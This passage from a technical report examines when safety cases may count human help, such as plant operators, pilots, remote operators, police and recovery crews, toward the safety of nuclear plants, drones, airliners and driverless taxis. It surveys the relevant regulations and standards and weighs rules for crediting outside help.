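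- **Access and equipment.** The operators can reach the equipment, the fire has not damaged it, and any keys, ladders, radios or breathing apparatus are ready to use.
- **Surroundings.** Heat, smoke, noise, radiation and poor lighting do not prevent the work or block the route in and out.
- **Procedures and training.** A written procedure covers the action, and everyone who might have to perform it has trained on it.
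- **Staffing.** Enough trained people are available on every shift, and none of them has to fight the fire, guard the site or run the control room at the same time.
- **Demonstration.** A crew carries out the action, as realistically as the plant can safely arrange, within the time available.

The staffing condition would rule out many informal arrangements. A firefighter who knows how to open a valve does not count as the valve operator during a fire, because both jobs may need doing at once. The same person may do either job on different shifts, as long as someone else covers the other.

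One plant's file, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, runs to 98 pages and includes estimates of how quickly smoke detectors respond, photographs of the equipment operators would handle and floor plans of the fire areas.

### How much spare time a manual action needs

The clock starts when the operators receive the first cue to act and stops when harm would occur if they did nothing. Within that period they have to understand the problem, collect their equipment, travel, do the work and check the result. For feasibility:

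time available ≥ time to diagnose + time to carry out the action

Operators need more time to act reliably in a real fire than they take in a demonstration. They may meet a locked door, a stiff valve or a faulty radio, or be at the far end of the site when the fire starts. Some crews are also slower than others.

In 2004, the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much time to add to a demonstration's result to allow for real conditions. In one of their cases, two workers protect a cooling system by pulling three electrical breakers and closing a valve. The assumed demonstration took 24 minutes from the start of the fire to the final check. The experts' estimates for real conditions ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which took four minutes in the demonstration. They estimated that this step would take between five and 14 minutes in a room that might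 have water on the floor.

The panel then made the task harder by supposing the fire had already closed three other valves, which a worker would have to reopen. A 32-minute demonstration became roughly 43 to 60 minutes. The experts eventually recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time, so an action demonstrated in 24 minutes would need at least 48 minutes available.

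The NRC published the panel's factor of two to illustrate a way of thinking about uncertainty, not as a rule, and it lets plants justify a different margin. The factor is based on six people's judgement about imagined fires, without measurements of crews in real ones. Applying it is still better than using the drill time alone, which leaves no margin.

The margin is useful only if the demonstration is realistic. The NRC wants the plant to pick an established crew at random, and its panel warned against choosing the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare. Workers should start as far from the scene as they reasonably might be, and the plant should allow time for them to finish what they are doing. If smoke could seriously affect visibility, the panel would give the action no credit. For complicated actions, such as those in which several people must work in a fixed order, the NRC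 expects repeat demonstrations, since a route that was clear one year may be blocked by a locked gate the next.

Some human actions cannot pass, however carefully the plant prepares. The NRC acknowledges that a pass-or-fail assessment may be impossible when a task is complex and only a few tens of minutes are available. The plant may then have to change its design so that it no longer relies on people for that task.

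### Off-site equipment and staff

The NRC's fire guidance lets a plant count staff it calls in from home if they arrive in time and have no conflicting duties. A separate, stricter clause of the fire regulations requires the operators needed to reach and maintain a safe shutdown, not counting the fire brigade, to be on site at all times.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 made dependence on outside help a more pressing issue. An earthquake and tsunami cut power to several reactors at once, a common-cause failure, and devastated the area around them. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to plan a three-phase response to a long loss of power. Staff first use equipment installed in the plant, then portable equipment stored on site, and finally equipment and supplies from elsewhere, which must be enough to keep the fuel cool indefinitely. The plant owners jointly set up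 depots in Memphis and Phoenix to supply the last phase.

Outside help therefore counts, but only after a period for which the plant has been shown to cope without it. The owners have also arranged the equipment in advance, so it is much closer to a controlled resource than to help that outsiders might volunteer.

### Emergency plans for drones

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from a group of aviation authorities called JARUS, is a method for deciding whether a drone flight is safe enough to authorise. An operator works out a ground risk class, a score that rises with the danger to people below, and then adjusts it for safety measures. Version 2.0 (JARUS, 2019) had three such measures: keeping people out from under the drone, softening its impact and having an emergency response plan.

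The plan served mainly to avoid a penalty. In Traficom's *SORA risk assessment*, the Finnish transport agency's version of the scoring, having no plan, or only a weak one, adds a point to the ground risk class. A plan of medium robustness leaves the score unchanged, and the table entry for high robustness is "N/A". SORA does not support flights with a final score above 7, so a flight that would otherwise score 7 would need the much more demanding "certified" category if its operator had no adequate plan.

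JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) no longer counts the plan in the ground risk class. In workshop slides, EASA (2023), the European Union's aviation safety agency, briefly explained that the measure had been "causing confusion" and had moved to Annex E, which covers the operational safety objectives drone operators must meet.

The confusion is understandable, although EASA's slide does not explain it. EASA describes an emergency response plan as limiting the escalating effects after the operator loses control of the operation. The other two measures reduce the number of people the drone might hit or the harm it does when it hits them. Version 2.5 also requires more definite evidence. An operator must show a tenfold reduction in the number of people at risk to lower the score by one point for keeping people out of the way. A plan to call an ambulance could save a life, but it does not reduce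 the number of people under the drone.

JARUS kept the plan as a safety objective but removed its effect on the risk score. A regulator can require a measure without letting anyone count it as a reduction in risk. Chemical plants, similarly, have fire brigades that their LOPA studies leave out. EASA has since based its own guidance on version 2.5, and EU Drone Port's *SORA 2.5* identifies the decision as ED Decision 2025/018/R.

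### Pilot response and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliner manufacturers also credit human action, since they may assume that trained pilots will deal correctly with certain failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how much can depend on that assumption. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined what Boeing had assumed about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

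Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which tilted the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. One faulty sensor could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. To stop it permanently, they had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches.

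Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow the memorised procedure if the problem continued. The wording about time came from flight-test guidance in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed "immediate action" by the pilot and therefore treated the heavy control forces as lasting no significant time.

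Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, it could accept a less demanding standard for MCAS.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a flight simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. The accidents involved another common-cause failure, because the same sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to pick out one problem among several.

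The crews' actions are more instructive than the verdict that they responded too slowly. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to counter this about three seconds after it ended, but reversed only part of it. The crew later used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

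The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 automatic stabiliser movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault and landed safely. They noticed the stabiliser moving and used the cutout switches to turn off its electric trim. When they turned the trim back on, the problem returned, so they turned it off again for the rest of the flight.

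One crew in three brought the aircraft down safely, which matches the NRC's example of an action that is feasible but not shown to be reliable. The pilots who crashed reacted fairly quickly at first, so they might have passed a test of reaction time alone. Recognising which of several problems to deal with first was harder, and Boeing's simulator sessions had not tested that.

The Flight Safety Foundation quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. A joint FAA and industry study had pointed to the lack of such methods in 2002, sixteen years before the first crash. The NTSB did not conclude that manufacturers should stop relying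 on pilots.

### The tests compared

The airliner column below covers the 737 MAX assessment and the FAA rules behind it. Drones have no column because SORA's ground risk score rated the emergency plan as a whole.

| Test | Chemical plants | Nuclear plants, actions after a fire | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: the helper does not share the cause of the trouble | Demanded. A work group counts once per scenario | Demanded in part. The fire must not disable the equipment or instruments the operators need | Not tested. The sensor fault that activated MCAS also set off distracting alerts |
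| Time: help can finish before harm occurs | Demanded. About 20 minutes for an operator answering an alarm | Demanded, with spare time for uncertainty. The expert panel suggested twice the demonstrated time | Assumed. FAA guidance expected "immediate action" |
| Information: the helper learns of the problem and what to do | Demanded. The alarm must announce itself | Demanded. Instruments must also confirm that the action worked | Demanded. Alerts must be clear even when several occur together, but the simulator tests left the others out |
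| Training: the helper knows the task | Demanded, with a procedure for the alarm | Demanded, with a written procedure for each action | Demanded. Boeing assumed that pilots would follow memorised procedures |
| Capacity: enough people are free to act | Demanded. Somebody is always at the alarm | Demanded. Enough people on every shift, with no conflicting duties | Partly considered. The task must not need exceptional skill or strength, but Boeing did not test the workload from several alerts |
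| Auditability: evidence shows that the response works | Demanded, but most companies do not test how people respond to critical alarms | Demanded. A crew demonstrates the action, and repeats it if it is complex | Partly demanded. The manufacturer submits a safety assessment, but the FAA had no standard method for validating assumed pilot responses |

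## What vehicle regulations and standards say about outside help

Vehicle regulations set less detailed conditions on human action than chemical and nuclear plants do. None of the main texts bans all credit for outside help in a safety case. Some rule out credit for a particular task, usually remote driving, and several allow credit for remote staff under certain conditions. The texts mostly mention police officers and firefighters as people the vehicle must obey or make way for, and seldom as people who might have to rescue it.

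### The United Nations regulations of 2026

The UN forum adopted two texts in June 2026 with shared technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to adopt. The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, cannot come into force before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

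Under both texts, the safety case must show that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) and that it does so at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This claim concerns the ADS alone, so a remote driver who takes over whenever the ADS cannot handle a situation does not help prove it and may count against it. People who clear stopped vehicles could more plausibly count towards the separate requirement that the ADS pose no unreasonable risk.

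In the UN texts, "MRC" stands for "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than "minimal risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The engineering standards body SAE has proposed a clarification in its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that would require any ADS that leaves its ODD to aim for a safe stopping place that complies with traffic rules.

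A manufacturer might never have to report that a vehicle stopped in a bad place. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a separate proposal, points out that the regulation requires no report when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC) in an unsafe location, and does not define an unsafe location. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts drafting the official guidance removed wording about the chosen stopping place in July 2026. They postponed the question of what to do when the place may have contributed to a collision before anyone moved the vehicle. Such a collision is the main danger for the taxi stopped in a traffic lane.

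### What the UN texts leave open about remote help

GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the binding text refers to something "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination. This disables an ADS feature until somebody lifts the order. It can prevent further harm, but it cannot move a taxi out of a traffic lane.

A later proposal for the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing in the regulation. A person helps the ADS with tactical functions, such as deciding on a manoeuvre, while the ADS continues to perform the whole driving task. The proposal refers readers to both the EU's regulation and the AVSC's best practice, even though the EU gives remote staff safety duties and the AVSC holds that they cannot perform safety-critical functions.

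In May 2026 the working group listed remote assistance among the matters its original texts had not addressed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Remote assistance is now on the programme for a second phase of work, which opens in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft amendments due by January 2029. A British paper from October 2026 suggests sorting remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and suggests possible new requirements for how an ADS must perform when expected remote support is not provided. Such a requirement would come close to writing the removal test into the regulation. A second British paper lists a manufacturer's obligations after an MRC as an open question, which fits Kröger and Brettin's finding that rules contain little about leaving an MRC.

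The draft guidance does provide for police help in one situation. An ADS must have strategies for responding to instructions from police and other "road safety agents", who might tell it to pull over or move out of the way. The manufacturer may meet this requirement by intervening remotely or by letting the officer drive. The provision applies only when an officer is already at the scene, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that one will come. The manufacturer should still have to show that the officer can get in, find working controls and switch the vehicle to manual driving.

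The guidance cannot create new obligations, and the forum is not due to adopt the revised version until March 2027. For now, a safety case under the UN rules may describe remote help, but there is no agreed test of how much that help contributes to safety. The United States is no further ahead, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration taking comments until July 2027 on topics for voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders.

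### When an EU safety concept includes a remote operator

EU rules are more explicit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area. It lists remote intervention among the "control strategies" that keep the ADS safe, alongside MRMs and collision avoidance, so a manufacturer may openly credit a remote operator.

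The operator may not drive. Under the regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may:

- start, restart or switch off the ADS, or ask it to perform an MRM
- confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is standing still
- after an MRM, ask the ADS to move the vehicle at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby
- change the route or stopping points
- help passengers in specified situations

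The slow move after an MRM matters most for the stopped taxi. At 6 km/h a vehicle covers 100 metres in a minute, which might be enough to get it into a side street. But the ADS still has to do the driving with whatever abilities it has left, so the operator can't move a taxi whose ADS has failed completely.

If a manufacturer includes the operator in its safety concept (its description of the safety measures designed into the ADS), it must meet further requirements. Passengers must be able to call the operator over an audiovisual link, and the vehicle needs cameras that show the operator its interior and surroundings. Motional's arrangement, in which remote agents have no view of the cabin, would not meet the requirement for an interior view. The operator must also be able to open powered doors remotely. The manufacturer must document what triggers a request to the operator, and the vehicle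 must record each request and reply.

A more demanding condition is that if the abilities of the ADS depend on remote support, the manufacturer's test scenarios must include failures of that support. A safety case that credits the remote operator must cover cases where the operator does not respond or the network fails. This is vehicle law's closest equivalent to the nuclear regulator's requirement that a fire must not disable the instruments operators rely on.

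However, the performance requirements do not set a response time, a minimum staffing level or a maximum number of vehicles per operator. A manufacturer that installed every required camera could meet them with one operator for a thousand taxis. The regulation leaves the safety of operation in traffic to member states.

### Leaving an MRC under EU rules

The EU regulation requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. The vehicle may leave this minimal risk condition (MRC) only after the automated driving system (ADS), the operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. After a crash, the ADS may not resume normal operation until a person or system has confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe state.

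Requiring this confirmation might not have prevented the Cruise accident, in which a robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. The regulation requires an automated driving system to stop after a crash, but also to aim for a minimal risk condition. Confirmation is required only before the vehicle resumes normal operation, so a manufacturer could argue that the vehicle may pull over without it as part of a minimal risk maneuver. A safety case needs a separate claim that the vehicle stays still until somebody has confirmed that no one is underneath.

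The regulation also lets a recovery crew member manually drive a vehicle that has no ordinary driver's seat, from inside or by remote control, but only at up to 6 km/h. When using the remote control, the crew member must stay within 10 metres of the vehicle and keep it in direct sight. This is a reasonable way to clear a lane on a quiet street, but on a motorway it would put a person on foot beside fast traffic, and the safety case would have to count that person's risk too.

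Risk to occupants or other road users is "unreasonable" if it exceeds the risk from a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. When a taxi breaks down, a human driver can put out a warning triangle, wave traffic past or ask someone to help push. An empty driverless taxi can do none of this, so a manufacturer that leaves out recovery may struggle to show that its vehicle poses no more risk than a manually driven one.

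An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires the manufacturer to secure safety management through arrangements, which may be contracts, with any organisation involved in deploying its ADS, including service providers. This description fits a remote operations contractor or a towing firm well, but it fits a fire brigade poorly because a fire brigade takes no part in deployment. For automated valet parking, the amendment also makes the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, whoever else is involved, and requires its operating manual to define every role needed for safe operation and name the people responsible.

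### Germany's technical supervisor and the Swiss operator

Germany has its own rules for some of what the EU regulation leaves to member states. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a "technical supervisor" is responsible for each one. The supervisor must be human and can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres remotely, but does not steer.

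Suppose a lorry is blocking the taxi's lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. The taxi must enter an MRC, suggest a manoeuvre to the supervisor and send the data needed to assess it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. Whenever the vehicle enters an MRC, the supervisor must contact anyone on board without delay and start any measures needed to protect traffic.

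The Act also limits how far the vehicle may depend on the supervisor. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) by itself. It must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and it must request decisions early enough for the supervisor to make them. A German safety case can therefore credit the supervisor with shortening the wait after a stop, but it cannot depend on the supervisor to bring the taxi safely to rest. The duty to act "without delay" does not establish how long supervisors take, so the deployer still has to measure this.

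Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since March 2025, allows driverless vehicles on officially approved routes only if an operator monitors them from a control centre. This requirement suggests that the operator has a safety role. But having an operator on duty is weak evidence of what happens when several vehicles stop at once, so the deployer also needs evidence from exercises or service records.

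### Britain and California

British law comes closest to forbidding credit for a person who monitors the vehicle and is ready to intervene. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A manufacturer seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle therefore cannot argue that an employee watches the road on a screen and will brake in time. In trials, however, the government's code of practice says a driver or operator, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, should be ready to take control, so that person's reactions are central to the safety argument. A company moving from trials to an authorised service has to remove that person from the argument and check that the argument still holds.

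The Act allows for slower help. It provides for licensed operators of journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, and these operators would have to detect and respond to problems on the way, such as a stopped taxi. Their exact obligations are less clear, because the government had yet to develop the secondary legislation, including the rules on operator licensing, when the law firm Shoosmiths wrote *UN automated driving regulation* in 2026. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, also set out a licensing scheme for companies that drive vehicles remotely.

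The Act also addresses the emergency services, but only by requiring ministers to consult them before permitting an automated taxi or bus service that is likely to affect them substantially. Being consulted does not oblige a fire brigade to move taxis, and it can use the consultation to explain that it has no crews to spare for doing so.

Since July 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required companies running driverless vehicles to staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each vehicle with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

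These duties make it more likely that an officer who comes across the taxi can do something about it. A deployer can use them as evidence for that, but not as evidence that an officer will come. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to the fleet, so a taxi that cannot move will stay where it is even after receiving the instruction.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports changing what companies report from testing. They would report system failures relevant to the driving task instead of "disengagements", in which the automated driving ends for any of a range of reasons. Commenters had complained that the disengagement reports were full of routine, harmless events. The change should make the data more useful for judging the ADS but less useful for counting how often people step in.

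### What UL 4600 includes in the assessment

Among the voluntary standards, UL 4600 requires the broadest safety case. Its treatment of people can seem contradictory because it covers products that operate without human intervention, yet the "item" under assessment includes both the vehicle and the services that support it.

The two are consistent if "without human intervention" means nobody has to supervise the driving. A taxi can meet that condition on every ordinary trip and still need a technician to clean its sensors or an assistant to respond when it gets stuck. Those people are part of the item, though not of the ADS. A deployer may then credit them if its argument covers their failures as thoroughly as it would a sensor's.

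The same remote assistant can therefore play different roles in two safety cases for the same taxi. The central claim under the UN rules is that the ADS can perform the driving task, and the assistant adds no support for it. UL 4600 instead requires a case that the whole item is acceptably safe, and the assistant may be essential to that case. A deployer that copies its UN safety case into a UL 4600 assessment would leave out part of what the assessor has to examine.

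UL 4600 expects the deployer to argue for a probability that people will fail, and an independent assessor to challenge it. Chemical plants, by contrast, use a fixed failure probability for an operator answering an alarm. Police and bystanders are not support services in the ordinary sense. A deployer could include their help as an assumption about the operating environment, but would then need evidence for that assumption.

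### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, has for years given credit for the actions of people outside the vehicle. For each hazardous event, analysts rate how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how controllable the event is. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, possibly with support from external measures. These people include the driver, passengers, and anyone near the vehicle.

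The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. With the highest ratings for severity and exposure, controllability changes the result as follows:

| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
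| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

A fault might make the taxi brake to a halt in its lane. If analysts judge that 95% of the drivers behind would brake or swerve in time, they rate the event C2, and the function needs to meet only ASIL C. The analysts have credited the drivers behind, but that credit appears in the safety case only as the letter in the ASIL rating. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond promptly similarly led to a less demanding classification for MCAS.

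Such ratings can rest on little evidence. The standard's guidance accepts a test with 20 participants as a basic indication that an event is C2. If all 20 avoid the harm, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 85% of people would, because 0.85<sup>20</sup> is about 0.04. The definition requires 90%, and showing that with the same confidence would take 29 successes out of 29. Showing 99% would take 299 out of 299.

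### Why controllability suits an empty taxi badly

An empty driverless taxi has nobody on board to react to a fault, and a passenger usually has no pedals or steering wheel. That leaves other road users, who have no training or warning. The cautious course is to rate faults in the driving software C3 unless there is good evidence about how people nearby respond.

A more basic difficulty is that controllability describes a hazardous event that is over in seconds, while a stopped taxi presents the same hazard to each new driver who approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each driver who notices the taxi late has an independent 99% chance of avoiding it. If 100 drivers notice it late before a crew arrives, the probability that all of them avoid it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A collision would then be more likely than not, even though the event would qualify as "simply controllable"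 for each driver. An analyst who uses controllability for the moment of stopping needs a separate calculation for the time the taxi waits for the crew.

"External measures" look more promising for recovery crews. ISO 26262 uses the term for anything separate from the item that reduces the risk the item poses, such as crash barriers and fire-fighting systems in tunnels. On a broad reading, a crew that tows the taxi away would qualify. Engineers who rely on an external measure must specify what they need from it and pass that requirement on to whoever provides it. If they assume that a driver or someone else will act, they must specify the action and the controls that person will have.

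A deployer can write such a requirement into a towing contract, but police who were sent the same requirement would be free to ignore it. None of this applies to a taxi that stops as designed, because nothing has malfunctioned.

### Standards for the stop and for remote work

ISO 23793-1 (2024), the first part of a standard on the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), covers stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. A deployer can use it to support the claim that the taxi stops in a controlled way. The deployer needs a separate claim about whether the taxi may then resume and who decides.

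BSI has published two guides to remote operation, Flex 1886 on the system and Flex 1887 on human factors. Because they are guidance, following them does not entitle a deployer to credit for human intervention, but they can help an assessor break the claim "the operator will respond" into questions about the connection, the workstation and the operator's workload. A deployer that follows them has a better-designed control room but still has to measure how often its operators succeed.

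### Permitted, conditional or silent

Few of these texts use the word "credit", so the entries below rest on what each one requires or allows.

| Text | Remote staff and recovery crews | Police, firefighters and bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Silent on how much they count, with remote assistance left to the second phase | Silent, except that draft guidance would let an officer drive to carry out an instruction |
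| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Permits credit for a remote operator on conditions, but not for remote driving | Silent, though the operating manual must instruct public authorities |
| German Road Traffic Act | Permits credit for the supervisor, but the vehicle must reach an MRC alone | Silent |
| Swiss Ordinance on Automated Driving | Permits credit for the operator, whom it requires | Silent |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Rules out monitoring for immediate intervention, but provides for operators who respond to problems | Silent on credit, but requires consultation with emergency services |
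| Californian Assembly Bill 1777 | Silent on credit, but requires staff whom officials can reach | Silent on credit, but gives officials ways to contact the company |
| UL 4600 | Permits credit if the argument covers their failures | Silent, so any reliance needs its own evidence |
| ISO 26262 | Permits credit as external measures, for malfunctions only | Permits credit for people near the vehicle who can react in time |
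| ISO 23793-1 | No basis for credit, since it concerns the stop | No basis for credit |
| BSI Flex 1886 and 1887 | Guidance that can inform the evidence | Silent |

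## Choosing which interventions to credit

Because the regulations leave the matter largely open, a deployer has to choose its own rule for whose help the safety case may count. There are four candidates:

- Under the no-credit rule, the vehicle must reach an acceptable state alone, and the safety claim must hold even if nobody comes.
- Under the controlled-help rule, the strict answer from the start of the report, the deployer may count only controlled resources.
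- Under the measured-help rule, the looser answer, it may also count police, firefighters and bystanders, at a cautious rate taken from records.
- Under the human-comparison rule, it may rely on outsiders as much as human-driven cars do, since those also break down and need the emergency services.

Hardly anyone defends one of these rules by name, so readers usually have to infer the rule from a design proposal, a company's letter or a definition of acceptable risk.

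### The no-credit rule

Brettin and colleagues defend the no-credit rule for one part of the problem, stopping the vehicle. They would allow teleoperation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) without the radio link, since an ADS that cannot handle a situation without an operator may also be unable to stop safely without one.

They would resolve this with a separate on-board system used only to bring the vehicle to an adequate stop. Teleoperation could then be used wherever that system works. In their example, the ADS can drive on a certain highway in dry weather, and a remote operator can take over in rain because the vehicle can still stop itself safely. Neither the ADS nor the operator can handle snow. A regulator might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

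This simplifies the safety case. The radio link depends on phone masts that the manufacturer does not own, and under the proposal it would need only ordinary quality management, without an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. In return, the manufacturer gives up a popular selling point, that remote operators can take a vehicle anywhere its ADS cannot go. Brettin and colleagues also concede that a vehicle able to stop itself this well already counts as highly automated, so the proposal offers little to a company that hoped teleoperation would spare it the work of building one. One of the four is employed by Vay, which runs remotely driven cars, so the proposal comes partly from within the industry.

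Other sources support the same rule more briefly. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply from remote staff. Conference slides by Koopman (2026) include the condition that safety must be assured even in a communications blackout.

### A stop that depends on the driver behind

When a remotely driven car loses its link, the simplest thing it can do on its own is brake in a straight line to a stop. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, using about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. In each scene, one vehicle followed another. They made the front vehicle brake at 3.41 m/s², well short of a full emergency stop, and checked whether a human driver behind would hit it. The driver behind could brake at up to the same rate, after a delay. Two models of that driver gave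 the ranges below.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Scenes ending in a collision | The same, if the front vehicle brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h with a two-second reaction time, that gap is 28 metres, more than many drivers leave in a city. Gentler braking by the front car helps the driver behind but lengthens the stop, so the front car may hit something ahead or drift out of its lane.

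These percentages are not crash rates, because successive video frames of the same two cars count as separate scenes and the simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often somebody is following closely. Brettin and colleagues offer the simulation only as evidence that such collisions are plausible. They also argue that the driver behind cannot react in time to avoid the harm, but this goes further than their results. With a one-second reaction time, more than nine in ten scenes end without a collision.

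The braking car depends on the driver behind to react, because without that reaction any closely followed stop could end in a crash. By the removal test, a deployer that relies on such a stop has credited that driver, just as an ISO 26262 controllability rating does. Nobody can use a public road without relying on other people to brake, so no deployer can follow the no-credit rule strictly. A workable version would let deployers count the reactions that every motorist relies on, but not a stranger's response to a sudden stop with no visible cause.

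The taxi stopped in a traffic lane reached its minimal risk condition (MRC) without help from the deployer's staff, but a lane is acceptable only for a short time. With the invented figures used earlier, a taxi that stands there for a day has about a 7% chance of an injury crash. To stay under one such crash in 10 million trips, the deployer would have to make these stops 72 times rarer, or fewer than one in 720,000 trips. Even that limit is lenient, because it counts only one day of risk, while the no-credit rule assumes that nobody comes to move the taxi on the second day either.

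Engineering can bring a taxi closer to meeting the no-credit rule, for instance by adding a backup computer that can still drive it slowly to the kerb. The deployer could also avoid streets with nowhere to pull in. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that a vehicle should perhaps stay out of an area it can drive in if its MRM there would end in an unacceptable position. But a taxi with a broken driveshaft is stuck whether a person or a computer was driving, so human-driven taxis would fail the rule too.

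### Nearly thirty reasons for stopping

Kröger and Brettin also give the best evidence that "alone" is not always enough. They collected nearly thirty reasons why an automated car might perform an MRM and sorted them into three groups. Some arise while the car is within its ODD, such as a failed power supply, a lost radio link or a patch of fog. Others arise when the car reaches the limits of its ODD. The rest are things the designers did not consider, including what passengers might do.

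The reason a car stopped largely determines what can get it moving again. A car that stopped for fog may be able to drive on once the fog lifts, but one with a failed power supply probably needs a tow truck.

Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons with scenario trees. Each tree starts from one cause and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions, leading to different end states. Groups of up to eight knowledgeable people drew up the trees in two brainstorming sessions. In most cases, the car could start its MRM safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or fell outside its design, which led Kröger and Brettin to ask whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, because staying where it was seemed riskier.

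They conclude that remote and on-site help both appear indispensable, at least while such cars are first coming into use. They also report that ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to interact with the system before a vehicle that has stopped by itself resumes its trip.

Outside help can be "indispensable" without being reliable enough to credit. Kröger and Brettin's exercise shows only that cars will sometimes be stuck without it. They studied private cars, and they say that fleets raise further problems, such as finding room on the hard shoulder for several vehicles at once. They also doubt that the help is reliable enough, because they think remote operators are rather likely to make mistakes. They find it paradoxical to hand the hardest cases back to people when the purpose of automation was to remove human error, and in the long run they would like to do without outside help.

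Still, their findings are strong evidence against applying the no-credit rule to the period after a stop. A safety case that assumes no one ever responds to a stop would describe an unworkable service.

### The controlled-help rule

In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe a design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that follows the controlled-help rule, though they don't name the rule. An on-board monitor called a dependability cage checks that a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles. When the vehicle no longer meets its safety requirements or leaves its intended operating conditions, responsibility passes gradually to a remote safety operator, who sees live sensor data in a command centre. The researchers evaluated the method in a laboratory and on a test track, using parcel delivery as the case study. A safety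 case built on this design would credit the operator, because the operator is the fallback.

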